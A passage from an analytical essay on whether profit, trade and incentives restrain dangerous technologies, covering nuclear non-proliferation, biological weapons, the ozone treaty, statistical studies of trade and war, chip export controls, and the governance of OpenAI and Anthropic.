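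On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

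Some of America's friends blamed Baruch's manner, and Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that American inflexibility displeased Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. The experiments on control also suggest that showing distrust can discourage cooperation. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's files to show that his foreign minister, Molotov, added inspection to the Soviet proposals after Americans criticised them for lacking it. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

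Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Gentler wording is therefore unlikely to have saved the plan. It is harder to say what Stalin would have done if the United States had stopped making bombs during the talks, because no American official offered that.

### Civil technology in return for restraint

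President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. He proposed sharing civil nuclear technology through an international agency, which opened in Vienna in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His approach left reactors in national hands and relied on inspection, a combination the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rejected in 1946. But it also gave governments a reason to comply, because they could lose access to the shared technology if they cheated.

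The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 formalised the exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty offers ambitious governments electricity and prestige, and it gives frightened ones some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs.

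India took the benefits of civilian nuclear aid without accepting the restraint that was meant to come with them. Canada gave it a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, and India promised to use it for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and described the test as peaceful. India had never joined the NPT. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later, so many Indian leaders wanted security that cheap electricity could not provide.

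The test also exposed a problem with competition among sellers. A country that attached strict conditions to its reactors could lose the contract to one with looser conditions, much as a country that charged laboratories for risk might lose them to its neighbours. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed common conditions so that no member could win business by relaxing its own.

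Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around such agreements. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that served Urenco, a European company which enriches uranium for power stations. He copied centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, returned home in 1975 and led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. Patriotism seems to have motivated him at that stage, after India defeated Pakistan in 1971 and then tested a nuclear device.

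From the late 1980s Khan and a group of businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya, whose order was reportedly worth about $100 million, also received a bomb design. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

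The desire for profit had spread the bomb, but it also made Khan's network easier to penetrate. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for Khan, later said he had passed information to the CIA, and newspapers reported that the agency had paid his family millions of dollars.

Inspectors also missed a large secret weapons programme that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had run partly at a site they had been visiting for years. They discovered it after the Gulf War of 1991. Until then, they had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. From 1997 the IAEA asked countries to give inspectors wider access, but many took years to agree and some never have.

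Yet far fewer countries have the bomb than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved. Many countries did not want a bomb, while others, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes.

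The exchange looks weaker in 2026. In May the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a passage saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. A government that sees such attacks may doubt that accepting inspectors makes it safer. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. Even so, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the treaty has 191 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

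### Fear against ambition

Once several governments had the bomb, their main protection against one another was deterrence, in which fear of retaliation checks ambition. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades and came close to fighting over Berlin and Cuba. In October 1962 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both men pressed their claims hard until the danger became plain, then gave up something they wanted, much as Montesquieu's kings gave up plunder when it was no longer profitable.

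During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Survivors disagreed about how close the captain came to firing.

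On 9 November 1979 screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack, because someone had run a training program on the live system. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false reading.

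None of these incidents began with a leader seeking conquest. The fear that deterrence relies on can make an officer more ready to believe that an attack is under way. The incidents can be read as proof of great fragility or as proof that the safeguards worked. Petrov, for instance, could not have launched a missile himself, and others would have had to accept his warning before any launch. But his superiors would have had only minutes to question it.

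The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a more recent and equally ambiguous case. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, but fear of them may have helped to end it.

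### Arms control in 2026

Treaties can reduce the fear that comes with nuclear deterrence by limiting weapons and letting each side check the other's. They helped reduce the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 of these are on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

The last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine prevented their return, so in the treaty's last years the two governments relied largely on their own intelligence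 services.

*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, blames President Trump for rejecting Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits during talks. His administration wants any new agreement to include China. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and expects that even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. Chinese officials say Washington is trying to shift its responsibilities onto others.

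Both positions make sense for a frightened state. A limit on only Russia and the United States would leave China's growing force unrestricted, while a freeze on every country's force would keep China far behind.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their governments made a similar statement with Britain and France in 2022. The five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, but those talks have not limited any weapons.

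The number of warheads available for use has begun to rise. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals. Deterrence depends on leaders receiving accurate information in a crisis and acting rationally on it, but Matt Korda warns in SIPRI's summary that leaders in authoritarian systems may not do either.

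### Buying the uranium and employing the scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear complex held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and employed thousands of specialists whose pay had lost most of its value. The United States feared that some of them would sell material or skills abroad, so it decided to buy uranium and pay for the specialists' work itself.

Under a 1993 agreement, later called Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme until it was fit only for power stations. An American company bought the diluted uranium and sold it to electricity firms. By the last shipment in December 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion, and fuel from the scheme had generated roughly a tenth of America's electricity for much of the period. Officials estimated that the uranium was enough for 20,000 warheads,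 assuming 25 kilograms per warhead.

The scheme suited almost everyone. Russia wanted money more than it wanted surplus uranium, the fuel had a ready market, and the American government could monitor the dilution. Russia kept enough warheads to destroy any enemy, so it sold nothing it needed for deterrence. The scheme is therefore limited evidence about how to persuade a state to give up weapons it wants to keep.

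The profit motive also hindered the agreement. The American buyer was a government corporation until 1998, when the government sold it to private investors. It enriched uranium itself, so the Russian fuel competed with its own product. Joseph Stiglitz, an economic adviser to President Clinton, had opposed the sale, arguing that a private owner would have a reason to keep the Russian uranium out. A dispute over payment for part of the shipments then threatened the agreement, and Congress set aside $325 million to settle it.

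The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons researchers to do civilian work at their own institutes, so they could earn an income without moving to Iran or North Korea. A similar centre opened in Kyiv.

There is some evidence that this worked. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey recorded only stated intentions, and scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some money also went to people who posed no danger. In 2007 congressional auditors found that more than half of the scientists on the projects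 they checked in a related US Department of Energy scheme had never claimed any weapons experience. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and some worried that cheap germ weapons would let poor states threaten rich ones. Giving them up therefore served American ambitions as well as humanity. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It provides for no inspections, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

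The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists had persuaded the World Health Organization in 1958 to try to eradicate smallpox, but Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior managers, later said that the country kept tonnes of the virus for use in weapons.

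In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The truth emerged mainly because people talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Researchers led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow band downwind of the plant.

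Fear seems to have been one of the motives. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues were convinced that the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991. If so, the lack of inspection was doubly harmful, because it hid the Soviet programme from the Americans and American restraint from the Soviets. People in the large organisation that ran the programme also had careers and budgets to protect, and the leaders they answered to wanted weapons their rivals lacked.

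It is uncertain how much inspectors would have achieved. The same vats can grow vaccine or anthrax, and staff can clean them in days. British and American experts who visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 saw equipment that made little sense for peaceful work, but their hosts insisted that it was for defence. In the 1990s governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' trade secrets and the country's own defensive research. Companies' desire for profit and a government's fear together blocked a check on other governments.

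### Profit and the ozone layer

For half a century manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because the gases were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The damage was an unwanted externality.

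A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, accounted for about a quarter. The companies questioned the science and formed a lobby against regulation. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, when it expected further controls, and largely stopped when the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to impose them. The substitutes would cost more to make, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

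In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica thinned drastically every spring. The following year DuPont said that it could support international limits on CFCs. With a ban on the way, the company best placed to develop substitutes could expect to sell a more expensive product to customers who had no cheaper choice. European producers suspected that their American rivals already had substitutes ready. Later events suggest that DuPont had only started developing them early, and that it became interested in profiting from them after regulation was threatened. The profit from substitutes then made it much easier to extend regulation.

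Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their own date forward to 1996.

The Montreal Protocol was an easy choice for the United States. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reproduces official estimates from the time that the agreement would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided. Cutting its CFCs alone would have cost the same and still brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. The benefit estimates depend heavily on the value that officials gave to lives many decades ahead, but even if they were ten times too high, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost. In the race models, by contrast, a state that pauses alone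 usually loses.

Poorer countries had more reason to hold out, since hundreds of millions of their people still had no refrigerator. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. From 1990 it also offered them a fund to cover the added cost of going without CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which they both did. The protocol barred members from trading CFCs, and later goods containing them, with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers.

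Production and use of the controlled substances have since fallen by about 99 per cent. The atmosphere is recovering more slowly because CFCs persist for decades. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, chlorine from these substances in the lower atmosphere fell by only 11.5 per cent between its 1993 peak and 2020. The assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

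Some manufacturers still cheated to save money. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although every country claimed to have stopped making it. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had kept using the gas because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities closed factories, and emissions fell quickly. Anyone with the right instruments can detect the gas in the air, even from another country, so the manufacturers could not keep their violations secret as Biopreparat had.

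Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce those as well. The producers had chosen them in response to the price of chlorine, at a time when nobody had put a price on warming.

### Why ozone was easier than the bomb

| Case | Who held the tool | Could outsiders see a breach? | What restraint offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | One state, with another close behind | Probably, if the authority owned all mines and plants | For Stalin, permanent inferiority or a promise |
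| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states at first, now nine | Often, but Iraq hid for years | Reactors, and fewer armed neighbours |
| Russian uranium | One seller | Yes, at the plants | About $17 billion |
| Biological weapons | States with ordinary drug-making equipment | Rarely, without defectors | Little that a cheat would lose |
| Ozone | A few large companies | Yes, in the air | Sales of substitutes, trade and aid |

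Having few producers helped with ozone, because negotiators could deal with a handful of firms. But small numbers do not guarantee agreement. Only two governments really mattered in the 1946 talks on nuclear weapons, and they failed to agree. Being able to see what a country is doing is not enough by itself either. Other governments saw North Korea leave the NPT and then test a bomb in 2006, but they could find no punishment that was both severe enough and safe to carry out.

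The availability of a substitute may have made the largest difference. Customers who want a cold refrigerator do not care which gas is in it, and DuPont could profit from either product. A government that wants a bomb for safety can sometimes accept an ally's protection instead, as West Germany did, though it then has to trust the ally. A government that wants a bomb in order to dominate its neighbours has no such alternative. Stalin was concerned with his country's rank, and the American offer would have left it second. The ozone agreement is therefore a good guide to dangers that arise as a by-product of making money, but a poor guide to weapons.

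The conditions that favoured the ozone protocol also occurred together. There were few producers, breaches were visible, a profitable substitute existed, and a rich country would have gained by acting alone. Almost none of these conditions held for biological weapons. With so few cases, nobody can tell which condition made the protocol succeed, or whether it would have succeeded without one of them. Chemical weapons offer a partial test, because the 1993 treaty banning them provides for inspections, which the biological convention does not. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so inspection did not stop a government that was willing to defy it.

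The record of nuclear deterrence is also hard to judge because people can only look back on a history that they survived. If a nuclear war had destroyed civilisation in 1983, nobody would be assessing that record, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Even if that problem is ignored, the record is too short to show how likely nuclear war is. Two hostile states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk had been 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 93 per cent. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent it would have been 46 per cent, and at about 3.8 per cent it would have been one in twenty. The record is therefore compatible both with a risk so low that war would probably not occur for several centuries and with one so high that war would probably occur within a few decades.

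Near misses add some information, but not enough to choose between these. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the combined chance was just under 10 per cent, but at 10 per cent each it was 65 per cent. Historians can establish what Arkhipov and Petrov did, but not how often other officers in the same position would have acted differently.

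## Statistical studies of whether trade prevents war

Political scientists and economists have tested Montesquieu's claim that states which gain from trading with each other have a reason not to fight. The nuclear age has too few cases for statistics, so they have used the thousands of smaller military disputes that states have had since the early nineteenth century.

### Pairs of states, year by year

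Most studies treat each pair of states in each year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1960 count as one and the same pair in 1961 as another. Researchers record how much the two states traded and whether they had a militarised dispute, which includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. They then estimate whether pairs that traded more had fewer disputes, after allowing for distance, relative power and other differences.

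Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, studied the years 1950 to 1985. They measured trade as a share of each country's gross domestic product (GDP), along with its recent trend. When both measures were one standard deviation higher, a dispute was 38 per cent less likely. Democracy in both states lowered the risk by 35 per cent.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied an earlier period, 1870 to 1938, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Low or moderate interdependence sometimes went with fewer conflicts, but high interdependence went with more, as Jackson and Nei (2014) note in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*.

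Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade rather than trade as a share of GDP. Suppose a nearly closed economy trades only 4 per cent of its GDP, half of it with one neighbour. By Barbieri's measure it depends heavily on that neighbour, but a war between them would cost it only 2 per cent of GDP in lost trade. Russett and Oneal (1999) replied in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* that trade still reduced conflict in data for 1950 to 1992. Trade as a share of GDP seems the better measure for testing whether gain restrains a state, because it shows how much the state stands to lose.

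Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, argued that peace between states comes from economic development, free markets and similar interests, and that these also explain the peace usually attributed to democracy. *Make Trade Not War*, published by the IEDM, a free-market institute in Montreal, reports that he found war became 37 per cent less likely with each one-point rise in the financial openness of the less open state. A one-point rise in democracy lowered the risk by about 12 per cent, but the two scales differ, so the figures cannot be compared directly. Development does not seem to account for the effect of trade. Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal (2003), in *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, controlled for development and still found that trade reduced fatal disputes between 1885 and 1992.

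Open capital markets may keep the peace without making anyone more reluctant to fight. Gartzke and two colleagues argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that the fear of economic loss may deter minor contests but usually fails to prevent disputes, because a government that knows its rival fears war can demand more. But a president who keeps making threats while investors pull their money out shows that he is serious, so the other side can give way before fighting starts.

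### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, asked why disputes had not died out as world trade grew. If two neighbours that both claim a river sell mainly to each other, a war would ruin exporters in both countries. War would do less harm if both could sell to the rest of the world, so they would have less reason to compromise. Trade between two states should therefore make war between them less likely, while their trade with other countries should make it more likely.

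Martin and colleagues found both effects in data for 1950 to 2000. Globalisation increased both kinds of trade over the last 30 years of that period. They estimated that, on balance, this raised the probability of conflict by around 20 per cent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart and had very little effect on distant ones. Near neighbours had roughly a 5 per cent chance of a dispute each year, so the increase was about one percentage point.

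### Why the causes are hard to separate

Fighting also reduces trade. Martin and colleagues estimated that when two countries fought, trade between them fell by more than 35 per cent and took about 17 years to return to normal. The fall began up to three years before the fighting, presumably because merchants expected it. Low trade can therefore be a result of approaching war. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put roughly $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. Oneal and Russett's *Causes of Peace* found that trade and conflict each affected the other between 1885 and 1992.

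One way to guard against reverse causation is to compare disputes with trade four years earlier. Martin and colleagues did this, but their result may not be robust. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, repeated their test for 1976 to 2014 and found no significant effect of either kind of trade with a four-year lag. Both effects appeared only when he used trade from the same year, when reverse causation is most likely.

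Another remedy is to find something that changes trade but has no other connection with conflict. Martin and colleagues used the tariff preferences that rich countries grant to poor ones, among other things. When Ito ran their published code, he found values such as 5 and 8 for a variable that should only have been 0, 1 or 2. After he corrected the error, the method no longer gave usable results.

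Omitted factors can bias the results either way. Allies trade more and seldom fight each other, so a study that ignores alliances will overstate how much trade prevents war. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, cites an estimate that NATO membership raises trade between members by 12 to 27 per cent in the long run. Neighbours also trade more, but they have more to quarrel about, so a study that ignores distance will make trade appear to raise the risk of war. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri left distance out. They controlled for both distance and alliances, though no study can control for every old friendship or grievance between countries.

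War is also rare. Ito's data contain 1,178 disputes in 267,344 observations, and only 90 of the disputes reached the level of war. Barbieri's data contain 14 wars. If half her pairs traded heavily and heavy trade halved the risk of war, the 14 wars would split roughly nine to five, but if trade had no effect, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in five. The wars are not independent either, since a war between two coalitions adds an observation for every pair of enemies. Most of the evidence in these studies is therefore about threats and skirmishes, and they provide little evidence about wars between great powers.

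Machine learning does not remove these problems. *Trade, Not Troops* (2026), by Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, reports that economic interdependence was the strongest predictor of peace in neural networks trained on more than a century of data. This does not show that interdependence causes peace, since a factor can predict an outcome without causing it.

### Aeroplanes as a natural experiment

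*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a working paper covering 1962 to 2014, is the best recent attempt to isolate the effect of trade. It relies on the fact that cheaper air freight helped some pairs of countries much more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft changed little for them. Politicians did not choose these distances, so the extra trade that came from better aircraft is unlikely to merely reflect good relations between the countries.

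Feng and colleagues found that trade reduced the likelihood and intensity of conflict. According to a CSIS article that one of them co-wrote, each doubling of trade reduces the probability of conflict by roughly 30 per cent. Feng and colleagues got similar results from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals, which suggests that it may weaken hostile motives as well as oppose them.

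Aircraft also carry tourists, students and diplomats, so some of the effect may come from contact between people rather than from economic gain. The estimate is an average over many kinds of states.

Ito's results suggest that the effect of trade varies widely with the types of government involved. For two democracies, his figures imply that doubling trade lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points, which is about 8 per cent of the average chance of 0.44 per cent. The effect was only about a quarter as strong between a democracy and an authoritarian state, and he found none between two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters and firms can punish an elected government for attacking a good customer. A modern autocrat may be able to make other people bear the loss, unlike Montesquieu's king, who collected the tolls himself.

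### What leaders expected in 1914 and 2022

Shortly before the First World War, the British writer Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly to be worthwhile. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two were at war a year later. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), explained such cases by arguing that leaders act on the trade they expect rather than on current trade. A state that depends on foreign markets and raw materials, and believes its rivals will soon cut it off, may decide to fight while it is still strong.

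Copeland thought the expectation that trade would decline helped explain Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, because German leaders feared that the British, French and Russian empires would shut them out. They did worry about markets, but in the crisis of July 1914 they worried more urgently about Russia's growing army. Evidence of such expectations is also easy to find in hindsight, since somebody in any large government will have predicted that trade would decline.

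The 1914 crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade with each other had already shrunk. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until 1906, when it closed its border to Serbian livestock to put pressure on Serbia. Serbia found other buyers, and by 1914 each country had less to lose from fighting the other. This fits what Martin and colleagues would expect, but it does not explain why Germany supported Austria-Hungary at such risk to its own trade.

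Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though the European Union, which supported Ukraine, had bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. Direct trade between Russia and Ukraine was a weaker restraint. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, its share of Ukraine's exports fell from about a quarter in 2012 to about a twentieth in 2021.

Copeland's theory fits the war only partly. The European Union planned to burn less gas in the long run, which gave Russia some reason for pessimism. But Russia had just finished Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline to Germany, and Europe had kept buying Russian gas after Russia seized Crimea. Vladimir Putin may have expected his customers to keep paying no matter what he did in Ukraine.

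Trade restrains a government from war to the extent that the government expects more trade in peace than in war. Suppose a country sells goods worth 100 a year. If it thinks a war would stop four-fifths of these sales, war costs it 80. If it thinks its customers cannot manage without its goods, war may cost it only 10, so buyers' heavy dependence can make a seller bolder. If it expects sales to fall to 30 even in peace, as Copeland's anxious states do, war cannot cost it more than 30.

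Putin may also have accepted a large loss. In 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A leader who wants to recover what he sees as lost territory may not weigh it against gas revenue.

### Dependence as a means of domination

Hirschman's study of Nazi Germany was about the power a large country gains over a small trading partner. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a newer form of this power, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Money, data and components often pass through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off a rival's access. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send payment messages. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure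 from the United States and the European Union.

Advanced computer chips pass through such hubs. American firms design most of the chips used to train AI, a Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and usually refused them. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment the following year.

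The controls reflect the danger that trade can strengthen a rival, which the basic theory of commercial peace leaves out. *Microchips and sneakers* (Zeng, 2024) connects trade with shifts in power as well as with the cost of disrupting trade. A country that buys running shoes gains little military strength, but one that buys AI chips might gain a lot.

The prospect of financial gain has pulled American policy the other way. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued that sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review, but kept the presumption for more powerful ones. The government therefore stood to make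 money from exports it had restricted for security reasons.

China responded by using its own hub, the processing of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It processes most of the world's supply, and in 2025 it tightened export licensing for them. That autumn, both governments suspended some of their restrictions. Each could hurt the other, which encouraged a bargain, but each also had a reason to end its dependence before the next dispute.

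If they succeed, trade will restrain them less. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If Chinese firms could buy those chips freely, a war over the island would cut off their supply. Because controls already keep the chips out of China, it has less to lose from such a war.

### How much restraint trade provides

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, estimated the trade-off between bargaining power and avoiding war for the United States and China. Their model combines trade data with a negotiation in which each leader privately knows how much his country would suffer in a war. When war would hurt both sides more, they settle more often. But the side with more to lose has to concede more, so reducing dependence on a rival strengthens a country's bargaining position but also makes war more likely.

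In Mayer and colleagues' main calculation, the United States raises the cost of importing from China by 25 per cent, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls by about three percentage points. Allowing for the risk of war lowers the best increase in trade costs from 13 per cent to 8. These figures assume that any dispute in 2018 would have ended peacefully, but they had no data to estimate the chance of this. If it was 70 per cent or less, a small reduction in trade would make the United States safer on balance, because the country would suffer less in a war that was already likely.

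The model also suggests that trade is a small part of what deters the two countries. Mayer and colleagues estimate that a conventional war would cost up to 14.4 per cent of American consumption. Lost trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of that, and damage to the economy for most of the rest. The prospect of losing trade might deter a government that was nearly undecided, but a government willing to accept the destruction would probably accept the lost trade as well.

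If the estimate by Feng and colleagues is right, the effect of trade on disputes is still large enough to matter. Two neighbours with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a dispute have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one over ten years. Doubling their trade would cut the yearly chance to 3.5 per cent and the ten-year chance to about 30 per cent. Broad cuts in trade would lose this benefit, though CSIS accepts that a country may sensibly find other suppliers for a few goods that give a rival leverage, as Europe might have done with gas.

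The desire for gain seems to restrain war best when trade is a large part of both economies and neither side can easily replace the other. Leaders must also expect trade to continue in peace and stop in war, and they must answer to the people who would lose from a war. France and Germany have met most of these conditions since the 1950s, but they also became democracies in the same alliance, so their peace cannot be credited to trade alone. The United States and China meet fewer of them. Their trade is large, but both are trying to replace it, and China's leaders do not face voters. If those leaders saw Taiwan as a matter of national status, the prospect of losing export sales would be unlikely to stop them from going to war over it.

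## The record of AI companies under promises, profit limits and law

The hope of profit can deter a government from war, but it can also lead a company to build something dangerous. OpenAI's founders had this danger in mind when they set up their laboratory as a non-profit in December 2015, so that it would not have to earn a financial return. OpenAI now sells AI to much of the world, and its rival Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Both companies tried to limit the influence of the profit motive, first through their legal structure and then through written promises. Lawmakers have since added fines, audits and liability.

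### OpenAI's profit cap

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 the non-profit created a company that took investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

Few investments return even ten times the money put in, so OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did not weaken the ordinary profit motive. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had become so successful that its owners might otherwise have held a large share of the world's wealth.

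The board's control was seriously tested once. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

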